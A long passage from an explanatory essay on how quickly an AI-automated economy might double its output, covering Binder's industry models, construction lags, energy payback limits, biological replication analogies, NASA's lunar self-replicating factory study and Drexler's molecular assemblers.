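Hanson later forecast much faster doubling in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He observed that growth became about 250 times faster with the arrival of farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of that size, he wrote, would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month, though his own multiples give three weeks to three months. Two past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and the pattern doesn't account for how long it takes to make steel or build a factory.

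### Objections to full automation

Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with him on the Effective Altruism Forum liked his analysis but thought it was of very little help in judging how likely an industrial explosion is. That criticism is fair because the calculation assumes full automation and so cannot show that it will happen.

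#### Tasks that machines cannot do

Aghion and Jones point out that essential tasks that are hard to improve may hold back growth. A few such tasks could therefore matter more than the thousands that machines do well.

The human tasks that would hold back industry are those within mining, manufacturing, construction and energy. Childcare could stay entirely human without delaying a steelworks. Trammell and Korinek show that machines could multiply quickly even if people were still needed to produce consumer goods, as long as machines could make more machines without human labor.

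Binder's answer is that if one task in twenty still needs people, those freed from the other nineteen can move to it. This allows industry to grow twentyfold, which is 4.3 doublings and takes a little under four years at his central rate. After that, annual doubling could continue only if the share of tasks that need people halved every year.

The argument treats workers as interchangeable. Millions of people could start clearing tables tomorrow, but only a few thousand may know how to repair the machines that pattern chips. If that repair work still needs people, production could stall long before it has grown twentyfold. Training more people would help, but it might take longer than industry takes to double.

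#### Know-how and long supply chains

In a discussion for Asterisk, Cotra and Lee debate when AI systems will meet a stricter condition, being able to keep expanding even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

One of Lee's reasons is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody has written down. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know, for example, which setting prevents a certain fault on a certain machine. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

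Cotra replies that companies will want to train AI on this knowledge because chips are so valuable. She also expects later systems to learn unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and trial and error, doing them badly at first. Trial and error could be slow in a chip factory. A top-priority lot took 34 days in the simulated plant, so 20 rounds on finished wafers would take nearly two years, though tests on individual steps would be faster.

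In practice, the specialists would still be at work when an expansion began, and AI could watch them and ask questions. Once one system had learned a setting, every new factory could use it, so tacit knowledge seems more likely to delay the first automated chip factory than the hundredth.

Lee also argues that AI depends on long supply chains. It needs chips and power, which require mines, timber, cables and thousands of other products. Robots may do 99% of a job while someone still has to climb a pole or crawl under a floor. These people also have to be in the right places, since a spare worker in Taiwan cannot unjam a machine at a mine in Chile. Lee guesses that such a society would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

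Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of the awkward remaining tasks, much as AI models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee is sceptical because similar forecasts have been wrong. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix.

Lee's doubts weaken the case for complete independence from people more than the case for fast industrial growth. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest and then expand the system. At 99%, the same number of workers could support a hundred times the output, which is more than six doublings. Employers would have to find and train these workers, and many would have to move to wherever the machines got stuck, so the expansion would probably be slower than Binder's central rate, though it could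 still be very fast by historical standards.

#### Prices that lose their meaning

If machines made nearly everything, many goods would become extremely cheap, and producing ten times as many of them might add little to GDP. Binder therefore forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP.

His tables are in dollars, but changing the prices would not change the growth rate. In the machine-and-steel example, a new machine takes 0.83 machine-years to produce whether steel sells for $500 or $5,000 a tonne. Prices don't affect the growth rate in the full equation either, as long as each industry makes one uniform product. When every industry grows at the same rate, "doubling" means twice as much of everything.

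The tables treat each industry as uniform, so a dollar spent on machinery counts the same whether it buys part of a simple conveyor or part of a precision grinder. They can't show a shortage of one special machine if its makers are grouped with others that can expand easily. More detailed data would help, but not with machines that only one company knows how to make.

Prices are a bigger problem for Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate. A robot can earn $240,000 a year only while employers are still paying people $40,000 for the same work. In Hanson's model, wages fall along with the price of the machines that replace workers. So the five-month payback time could be right for the first robots but much too short for the hundred-millionth, even if that robot took no more steel or machine time to build.

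#### Running out of customers

People must also want all this output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, excluding goods that would only become affordable later, such as custom-built mansions.

Tenfold growth is about 3.3 doublings, which would take about five and a half years from the time the economy reached its full speed if half of all output were reinvested. A lack of demand is therefore unlikely to stop the early growth, provided that the people who want the goods can pay for them. If the machines' owners receive most of the income and few others can buy much, ordinary demand could run out sooner.

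Beyond that point, continued doubling would need some other purpose. Governments might keep expanding to build more weapons than their rivals, and AI companies might want more chips and power stations. Otherwise, investors who expected no buyers for the output of the next thousand factories would have little reason to build them, even if the machines could do it in a year.

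## How construction time and today's mix of industries slow the doubling

Binder calculates a central growth rate of 0.788 a year by assuming that a new factory starts producing as soon as somebody pays for it. Binder also assumes that the economy already makes steel, machines and buildings in the proportions needed for that growth. Factories take months to build, which lengthens every doubling. Today's economy makes too few machines and too much of nearly everything else, which mainly delays the first doubling.

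### Why waiting costs more when growth is fast

Suppose every factory starts producing two years after its owner pays for it. If output grows 3% a year, owners paid for the factories opening now when the economy was about 6% smaller than it is today, so the delay hardly matters. If output doubles every year, they paid when the economy was a quarter of today's size, so the delay matters much more.

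Let k be the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, δ the yearly rate of wear, as before, and L the lag, meaning the average time between committing resources to new capital and that capital starting to produce. If the economy reinvests everything, the capital entering service now equals the output of L years ago, which was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate g therefore satisfies

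g + δ = e^(−gL) / k

The next table is illustrative arithmetic. It assumes no wear and sets 1/k to 0.8 a year, so each unit of capital produces 0.8 units of new capital each year.

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.0 years |
| 12 months | 0.49 | 1.4 years |
| 24 months | 0.38 | 1.8 years |

A two-year lag adds only about one year to the doubling time, because slower growth makes waiting less costly.

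If new technology made capital 100 times as productive but the average lag stayed at three months, growth would rise only 13-fold and the economy would double in about 29 days. Without the lag, it would double in about three days. A further tenfold gain in productivity would shorten the 29 days to 16, and halving the lag to six weeks instead would shorten them almost as much, to 18.

At today's productivity, by contrast, doubling the productivity of capital would shorten the doubling time by more than five months, while halving the three-month lag would shorten it by less than one. Anyone who forecasts doublings in weeks also has to explain how builders would cut the lag to weeks.

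### How long capital waits

The lag is shorter than the construction time because a builder doesn't commit all the materials at the start. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes a lag of about half the construction time. By that rule, the first-phase buildings of Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took seven and a half months, had a lag of under four months.

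The rule fails when a finished factory has to wait for something. An extra month of steady building adds about half a month to the lag, but a month spent waiting for a permit or a power line after the equipment is in place adds a full month, because all the capital is then idle. A permit that delays a project before anyone has bought materials adds almost nothing to the lag, although it does postpone the first factory. Tesla's permit in Berlin came at the end, so the wait for it added its full length to the lag.

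Binder recalculated his central case with separate lags for structures, which are mostly buildings, and equipment. Each month of lag slows growth more when the economy is growing faster, so he repeated the calculation until the growth rate stopped changing. These are the resulting annual growth rates.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
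| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.10 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The doubling time ranges from 10.5 months in the top left corner to 18 months in the bottom right. With six months for both kinds of capital, the one-line formula gives 0.59, which is close to the result of the full calculation with hundreds of industries. Equipment matters about as much as buildings because each makes up roughly half the capital in the fastest-growing economy, so a country that built factories very quickly would gain little if it still waited a year for machine tools.

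The official capital figures already include some of the cost of waiting. At 5% interest, an investor who ties up money for two years pays about 10% more for a factory. Binder ignores the overlap, so he slightly overstates the slowdown.

For his overall estimate, Binder uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. By his own rule, a six-month lag corresponds to a year of construction, which is slower than Shanghai and much slower than the three to six months he thinks robot crews could manage. He also doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels. The lags then reduce growth from 0.51 to 0.45 a year (12%) if plants keep today's working hours, and from 1.20 to 0.95 (21%) if they never stop. In the middle case, where plants run round the clock apart from normal stops, growth falls from 0.70 to 0.59 and the economy doubles every 14 months. If people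 also consume part of the output, doubling takes 2.2 years in his example.

### Lags industry by industry

In the third part of the series, Binder gives every industry its own lag. The data include 9 to 12 months to assemble an airliner, 12 months to build a ship's hull, three months to make a large transformer and 90 days to make an advanced wafer. Steel takes about three days and cement a week. For 19 industries, he adds a commissioning period, because plants such as smelters and chip factories take time to work properly after construction. He also counts the time materials spend in transit.

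Binder then supposes that AI removes all regulatory delay and speeds up physical work to the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. Commissioning and most production cycles become about three times as fast, while farming and forestry speed up by only a fifth. Growth is then 0.68 a year. He compares this with 0.63 from the simpler model with lags of 6 months and 1.2 months, although the table above gives 0.66 for those lags. Both figures are close to 0.68, so the extra detail makes little difference.

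Binder's treatment of queues is more questionable. He counts production time but leaves out the order backlog, which for transformers can run to years. That is reasonable if transformer factories have grown along with the rest of the economy. But many of his production times also have to fall a long way without any loss of output. A threefold speed-up would cut the time to make a wafer from 90 days to 30. In the simulated chip factory, only top-priority lots came close, at 34 days. Finishing every lot in 30 days would require spare capacity or far more regular production, and Binder's case leaves little spare capacity because the machines run round the clock.

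### Faster growth without new technology

Today's factories suit an economy with expensive workers and cheap loans. Part 3 estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow if it changed its methods, using only technology that exists or has existed. All the rates below include the shortened lags.

| Change in methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 12 months |
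| Drop whatever exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Build cheaper, shorter-lived capital, up to estimated engineering limits | just under 0.85 | 10 months |
| Both, plus better management and more labour-intensive methods | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Use old methods for the goods easiest to compare, and drop what exists only for workers | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
| Use old methods for all comparable goods, plus better management and cheaper capital, and drop what exists only for workers | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

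The largest saving from removing people comes from offices, both owned and rented. Removing people also eliminates payroll and personnel services, car parks, locker rooms and about a tenth of the cost of vehicles and process buildings. Binder is most confident about this change, and it does seem the safest.

Fast growth is the reason shorter-lived capital makes sense. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows a billionfold over a 30-year machine's life, so the machine is a negligible part of the capital stock for almost all of that time. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would free resources while they are still worth a lot. But foundations still have to carry their load and cables still have to carry their current, even if they will be used only briefly. Binder took his limits for each type of capital from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and says no measurements support them.

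Better management helps only modestly. Factories at the 90th percentile of their industry produce about 50% more than average from the same inputs, but Binder attributes only about a third of the difference to things AI could fix. Outside manufacturing he assumes a gain of 10%, close to the 17% improvement in the Indian textile mills and far below the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar assume. Half of the gain also comes from saving labour, which is already cheap in this economy.

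Cheap labour could change much more, because robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. Companies could then use many robots with simple tools where they now use a few people with expensive machines. In Binder's calculation, half of all industries cut their other capital per unit of output by more than half and more than double their robots. He bases this on studies of how companies respond to small changes in pay, which may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a twelvefold drop.

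Old American factories provide a partial check. Binder calculates that the growth rate implied by the national tables has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery. A mill with fifty workers and little equipment is expensive today, but it would be cheap if robots did the workers' jobs. He found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades, and had a program choose the cheapest method for each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Each method includes everything the industry bought that year, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses the construction and legal services that smelters bought in 1972. The exceptions are robots and computing, which always come from the 2017 tables.

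The 1.12 rate is fairly credible because it compares goods such as metals and electricity by the tonne or the kilowatt-hour. The rates above 1.6 are less credible because they also depend on comparing machinery by its inflation-adjusted price, and a machine tool made in 1987 is a different product from one made in 2017. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effect of declining ore quality or oil supplies for the new methods.

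### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

Machinery's share of American output has to rise from about 1% to 17%, and other industries can't buy the equipment they need to grow until machine makers have expanded.

The second part of the series begins with a simple version of this problem. Investors divert a share s of national income each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If producing a unit of output takes κ units of capital across the economy, this sector matches the output of the old economy after

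t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s) years

About 13% of American income goes into buildings and equipment. If investors diverted all of that to the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. If they diverted only 0.1% of income, it would take about twelve. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated sector generates most of its own growth.

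#### The 71-industry model

Binder then follows 71 industries separately. A planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to install new equipment, aiming to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. Every industry keeps its 2017 methods, and household consumption and net exports stay at today's levels. A planner who ultimately wanted something else, even shoes, would also do best to expand the machine-making industries first and switch to shoes near the end.

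Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Construction is somewhat slower. Utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, are slowest because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each unit of output. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry needs power. The next table shows how many years utilities take to grow, ignoring construction lags.

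| Growth in utilities | Today's hours, labour free | Today's hours, with robot and computing costs | Round the clock, with robot and computing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Running plants round the clock saves nearly two years, while the cost of robots and computing has little effect. By the third doubling, the economy has nearly reached its steady growth rate.

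In the round-the-clock case, a six-month lag on all new capital lengthens the time to the first doubling from 2.4 years to 4.1. That time also depends on how much output the economy reinvests.

| Most that the economy reinvests | No lag | 6-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Reinvesting more than about 70% of output makes no difference at this stage, because machine makers cannot expand fast enough to use the money. With a six-month lag and half of output reinvested, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years.

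Binder summarises the results as electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling takes about four years with either today's working hours and no lag, or round-the-clock work and a six-month lag. He doesn't give a result for today's hours with a lag, but it would presumably be nearer six years. His summary therefore relies on factories across the economy switching to round-the-clock work almost at once.

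Other assumptions are optimistic too. One is that the automated economy works properly from the first day, although early robot crews would still be learning. Another is that power stations are like those of 2017, which mostly burned fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, before lags, the steady growth rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with nuclear power, at costs projected for 2030. When a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power, Binder agreed.

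However, AI may arrive in an economy that has already spent years building robots, chips and power stations, and so has less adjusting to do. The same would be true of a country where machinery and metals already make up a larger share of output than in the United States. Binder expects that China could grow somewhat faster because its production uses more labour and less capital.

Demolishing existing buildings and equipment to reuse their parts would save little time. America has about $50 trillion of these assets, and much of that, such as shops and housing, is more than a fast-growing economy needs. Binder let his planner demolish any of it and reuse the parts, but this saved a few months at most. People are using most of these assets, and a house contains little that a steelworks can use.

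### Would advanced chip factories hold up the rest?

A model with 71 industries can miss a shortage within one of them. A commenter on the first part of the series argued that the main bottleneck could be factories for the most advanced chips, because doubling their output every year with current technology might be difficult. The commenter still thought a fairly fast industrial explosion was likely, but wanted someone to analyse the problem.

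Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips account for only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions. He said that if chip factories take longer to build than others, the economy can compensate by building more of them. He added that he had not looked at semiconductors in detail and might have missed a problem hidden within a larger industry.

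The commenter was not convinced, arguing that the outcome depends on whether a huge increase in spending can expand a very complex industry with long lead times, and that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling even if they were not at the first. Another reader suggested that the shortage might affect only the most advanced chips, because the machines that pattern them are especially hard to make, while production of older kinds could expand more easily.

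Binder's point about lead times is right for an economy that is already growing steadily. If a chip factory takes two years to start producing and output doubles every year, builders need to start enough factories now for an economy four times as large. That is affordable when chips are a small share of the total. But in the first two years of a boom, the only new chip factories to start producing will be those begun before it. If every robot needs a chip, a shortage of chips limits the number of robots, whatever fraction of the cost chips make up.

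How serious this would be depends mostly on how much computing a robot needs. The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that a server with eight chips can run about 30 robots at once. In the round-the-clock case, the transition model has about 20 million robots by year four. They would need about 5.3 million chips, about fifty times as many as xAI first installed in Memphis. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range Binder cites, the same robots would need more than 500 million chips, and the commenter would probably be right about the first few years.

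### Could superintelligence skip the slow start?

Binder's model has hundreds of millions of robots by year eight. In the discussion between Cotra and Lee, the slower view was that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, with self-driving taxis as the precedent. Waymo's technology works, but the company still needs years to build vehicles and win approval in each new place.

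A commenter under Todd's article expects far faster production, reaching a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, most of them much better than today's. The commenter's main evidence is that SpaceX moves about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. Since both companies face the same physical constraints, the commenter attributes the difference to how well people run them, and argues that a superintelligence could run a company better than anyone at SpaceX because it would think faster and could copy itself. The commenter also takes advanced nanotechnology seriously and sees no good way to set an upper limit on speed.

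The SpaceX comparison allows a rough test of the claim. If robot production grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter production did in wartime, it would take four and a half years to go from 10 million robots a year to a billion. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to eleven months. Starting from the 64,000 a year that factories were making in the third quarter of 2026, it would take nearly two years even with the speed-up. On these assumptions, the commenter's one-year timeline is possible only if ordinary companies build a very large robot industry before superintelligence arrives. A billion a year is about thirteen times what Denain and Rivière get for 2031 by extending the recent trend.

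The fivefold speed-up would also have to apply to mines, gearbox makers and power companies. A reader of Todd's newsletter similarly argued that the bottleneck is usually the flow of materials rather than the factory itself.

Electricity may be the hardest part. A robot draws about one kilowatt, and its share of a data centre adds about 0.4. A billion robots working round the clock would use 1,400 gigawatts, roughly two-fifths of the world's current electricity generation, and each further year of production would increase demand by the same amount. A superintelligent manager might convert car plants in weeks, but with today's kinds of power station, many of the robots would lack electricity.

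## The shortest doubling time that physics allows

New kinds of power station could multiply much faster than today's. In the fourth part of his series (2026), Binder estimates how much faster, starting from the energy needed to build energy equipment.

### Energy payback

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time, the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it, is ten days. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels, the stock grows by a tenth of its size each day. In general,

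growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

so the doubling time is at least 0.69 times the payback time, or about seven days for this panel. Free labour and perfect management would not shorten it. The rest of the economy can't keep outgrowing its panels either, because every furnace and robot needs power.

Binder first applies this to American industry with 2017 methods, assuming that robots do all the work, plants run round the clock and no money is spent on things that only human workers need. With today's mix of fuels, the economy can grow at up to 1.15 a year before accounting for lags. If it runs entirely on electricity from ordinary solar farms, the payback time for power generation rises to 1.6 years and the maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 17 months. Energy is by far the tightest limit, since steel mills have a payback time of under three weeks.

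Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but an economy that kept doubling on them would release vast amounts of carbon dioxide long before reserves ran out. Nuclear plants are large and slow to build. Binder therefore concentrates on reducing the energy needed to build solar capacity.

### The least energy that materials need

Separating a metal from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, which chemists calculate from the change in Gibbs free energy. No invention can get below it from the same starting materials. Binder's figures for some common materials, in MJ per kilogram, are:

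| Material | Today | Thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

Copper's minimum is negative because its ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it burns than freeing the metal requires. Producing copper still takes a lot of energy in practice, because the ore contains so little metal.

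The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly lowered that ratio. A plant that used the minimum would run infinitely slowly, so plants in a fast-growing economy would have to use somewhat more. Most of the energy savings would have to come from using less material.

### A power system designed to multiply

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because they have to last 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a system that lasts one year. Its panels are plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots roll out on the ground and fasten with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick. In a sunny place the film delivers 40 watts per square metre,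 averaged over day and night, and generates the energy used to make it in just over a day.

The rest of the system takes more energy to build. Batteries store energy for the night by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 km. The complete system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it, and nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, converters and power lines. This time would fall to 4.3 days if factories used the power on the spot, and rise to 28 days if the lines ran 3,000 km. If making each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the time for the 1,000 km system would be 3.4 days.

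Somebody also has to build the factories that make the panels and wires. In an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so the energy in its construction is spread over very little output. For each of 36 processes, Binder estimates how long the plant must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 16 days and a factory for power-electronics chips takes 151. Adding up the processes gives

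g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

with g per day. The solution is about 0.054 a day, at which the factories add some eight days to the payback time.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy in the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| The same, with time for processing and installation | 9 days |
| Energy in the factories too, but no lags | 13 days |
| Factories and all lags | 16 days |

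The 16-day doubling time is calculated for suppliers that are next door to one another. Binder finds that the doubling time stays under about a month even if every link in the supply chain adds 12 days.

#### How firm is the 16 days?

Several parts of the design are unproven. Nobody makes these double-layer perovskite panels at scale, and the battery's catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than the year it needs. Claude estimated the size of the plants, and most are up to six times lighter than comparable plants today for the same flow of energy. The delivery vehicles are 19 times lighter because Binder assumes they never stop. With the amount of equipment today's industries use, the 13-day figure becomes 32 days.

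Binder also assumes that most plants take two to three weeks to build, including making their materials, and that the hottest take up to five. Tesla took nine months to build its Shanghai factory. Changing only the construction time in a simplified version of Binder's equation gives a doubling time of about 24 days if plants take three months to build, and about six weeks if they take nine months. So the energy limit would allow fast growth even if factories took as long to build as today's fastest projects.

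Growth at this pace could not last long. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power. Doubling every 16 days, the panels would reach 100 terawatts in 40 days and exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, two ingredients of the perovskite. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and another design might avoid caesium. After four and a half months the panels would cover all the land on Earth.

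Binder doesn't claim that a whole economy could double this fast. He thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow the doubling much. But vehicles, robots and chips depend on longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he finds their limits much harder to calculate from basic physics. A top-priority chip wafer, for example, spent 34 days in the simulated factory described earlier, long enough for an economy doubling every 16 days to more than quadruple.

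### Flies, rats and a billionfold more robots

In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar range from biological doubling times, without designing anything. They argue that bacteria are too simple to rebuild an industrial economy, so they look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

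A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the note objected that animals start with ready-made ingredients. A fly larva's food already contains sugars and amino acids, as if a robot could pick finished parts off the ground. The commenter estimated that industrial equipment takes about 100 MJ per kilogram to produce and handles 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so it would need between four months and three years to process as much energy as it takes to build its replacement. The commenter suggested using the energy payback time of solar panels as a guide to the whole system, since the panels must power everything else, and expected thin-film panels to shorten that time.

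Food affects how fast a cell can double. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, estimate that a cell needs about 3 MJ to make a kilogram of dry mass if it gets its amino acids from outside, and about 30 MJ if it must make them itself. *E. coli* doubles in 20 minutes in rich broth, but microbes that live on ammonia take between a day and several months, and some in the deep sea crust take years.

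Someone replied to the commenter with the example of duckweed, a tiny floating plant that makes its own food from sunlight. The commenter answered with measurements showing that duckweed doubles every 1.3 to 4.5 days, which is still very fast. Duckweed is better evidence than flies or rats that something can copy itself in days from raw materials. But it takes its carbon from the air and its salts from the water, and it can't make products such as steel beams and power lines, for which industry has to crush and melt rock.

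#### Stretching the experience curve

Davidson and Hadshar also extend the experience curves from their earlier calculation until the Earth can support no more robots. At 100 watts each, about 10¹⁴ humanoids could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Fewer than 100,000 had been made when they wrote, so reaching that limit would take a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. They start from a doubling time of one year and assume that it falls in proportion to cost. The last column applies the same fall to a robot that costs $100,000.

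| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Final doubling time | Final cost per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 6 days | $1,600 |
| 3 | about 9 hours | $100 |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | a hundredth of a cent |

Energy rules out the last two rows. A plain steel robot weighing 50 kg would take 650 MJ to make. Making another 10¹⁴ would use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth for nearly four days, or about two days if steelmaking used only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. Smaller populations have more sunlight per robot, but they still have to wait for their solar panels to generate as much energy as it took to make the panels.

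The six-day result is possible in principle only if the curve holds for 30 doublings. The record of falling solar panel costs, one of the longest, covers a roughly millionfold increase, or 20 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and hold everything back. That seems likely, since power lines already use close to the least metal that can carry the current. Davidson and Hadshar use the calculation mainly to support their range of days or weeks, and don't predict doublings in hours.

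### Why small machines work faster

An arm with a one-metre reach that moves at one metre a second takes a second to cross its workspace. An arm a thousand times shorter, moving at the same speed, takes a thousandth of a second. If each movement adds a part of the same size relative to the arm, the small arm can build a copy of itself in a thousandth of the time. It can move at the same speed because the stress inside a moving part depends on its density and the square of its speed, and hardly at all on its size.

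By this reasoning, replication time is proportional to length, or to the cube root of mass. Living things follow a slightly weaker rule. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted 126 species and nine artificial systems and fitted the line

replication time = 1.78 × 10⁷ seconds × (mass in kg)^(1/4)

which gives under an hour for a bacterium, about a week for a one-milligram insect, seven months for something weighing a kilogram and ten years for 100 tonnes.

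The line is good evidence about organisms but very weak evidence about machines. Most of the artificial systems existed only on paper, so the chart shows the times their designers proposed. One that was built, a LEGO robot, copied itself unusually fast because it only had to join a few ready-made pieces. Freitas and Merkle acknowledge that replication time depends on the number of parts and the state of the raw materials as well as on size, and that nobody has worked out the scaling laws for machines.

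Small machines also lose much of their advantage when they pile up, because they share the same sunlight and shed heat through the same outer surface. Suppose a layer of machines weighs one kilogram per square metre, takes 30 MJ per kilogram to build and gets 40 watts per square metre from the sun. It needs nearly nine days to collect the energy for a second layer, however many machines it contains. A layer a tenth as heavy needs less than a day.

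Binder reaches a similar conclusion about nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. If these machines still had to store power overnight and send it across a country, they would double in weeks, like his other design. If they did everything on the spot, the thickness of the solar panels would limit how fast they could double, and he can't rule out energy production doubling in several days.

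### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

In the summer of 1980 a NASA team designed a factory that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. Their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposes landing a 100-ton "seed" factory that would expand using established processing techniques. The team assumed each copy would take one year to build.

According to Freitas and Merkle, an earlier NASA working group calculated that a 100-ton plant would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while a plant that copied itself would need less than 20. One plant would make about 170 tons a year. If the number of plants doubled every year, there would be about 8,000 after 13 years, and together they could make the million tons in under a year.

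That calculation depends on the copying time, which nobody had measured. The team also assumed the figure of 100 tons, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says they chose partly because NASA could plausibly send that much to the Moon. Another study, in the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), estimated that a 37-ton lunar installation could duplicate its main equipment in 90 days, assuming its chemical plant could process 40 times its own mass in a year.

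The hard part is closure, the factory's ability to make everything it needs, including its tools. John von Neumann had shown that a machine could in theory copy itself by following a stored description and then copying the description. But his machine took its components from a supply of spare parts rather than making them. The NASA report gives an extreme example in which a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

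Full closure can be very slow. The NASA team calculated that obtaining all 84 elements common in industry from lunar soil would lengthen the copying time to 100 to 1,000 years, because some are so rare there. Importing the difficult items avoids this delay, but growth then depends on how much can be shipped. A lunar factory described in *Space Solar Power Review* copies itself every three months and gets 10% of each copy's mass from Earth. Growing it a thousandfold would mean importing the mass of about 100 factories.

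Robert Frosch, then head of NASA, said in 1979 that the technology already existed and that development would take "a decade or so". The team proposed starting with a robot that assembled another robot from large components, then moving to smaller components, and finally having robots build the machines that make the parts. Georg von Tiesenhausen, a team member, set out a 20-year programme in *Self-replicating systems*. New leaders took over at NASA in 1981 and did not fund the work, so the project produced calculations and designs but no working factory.

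Freitas and Merkle thought large replicators were poor investments, partly because the owner would have to pay skilled people to operate them remotely for the 2 to 20 years they would take to grow a millionfold. Capable AI would remove much of that cost, but it wouldn't solve the problem of closure, which is getting the system to make everything it needs to copy itself. Replication would be easier to attempt on Earth, where a factory can buy whatever it cannot yet make.

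### Building atom by atom

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed much smaller replicators in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Tiny arms, which he called assemblers, would build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he allows a billion atoms for a complete replicator and a million atoms a second for its construction, so a copy takes

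1,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. He justified the rate by the scaling argument above. An assembler's arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human one, so a million movements a second would be slow for its size.

In another description of such a machine in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, one device becomes trillions in little more than ten hours. That is 40 doublings of 15 minutes each, and a trillion of these devices would weigh about 20 milligrams. Reaching a tonne would take another six and a half hours if nothing ran out. If making each kilogram took 30 MJ, the last doubling would draw about 17 megawatts, and much of that would become heat in a tonne of microscopic machinery. The replicators float in a bath of specially prepared chemicals, and the calculation leaves out the industry needed to make it.

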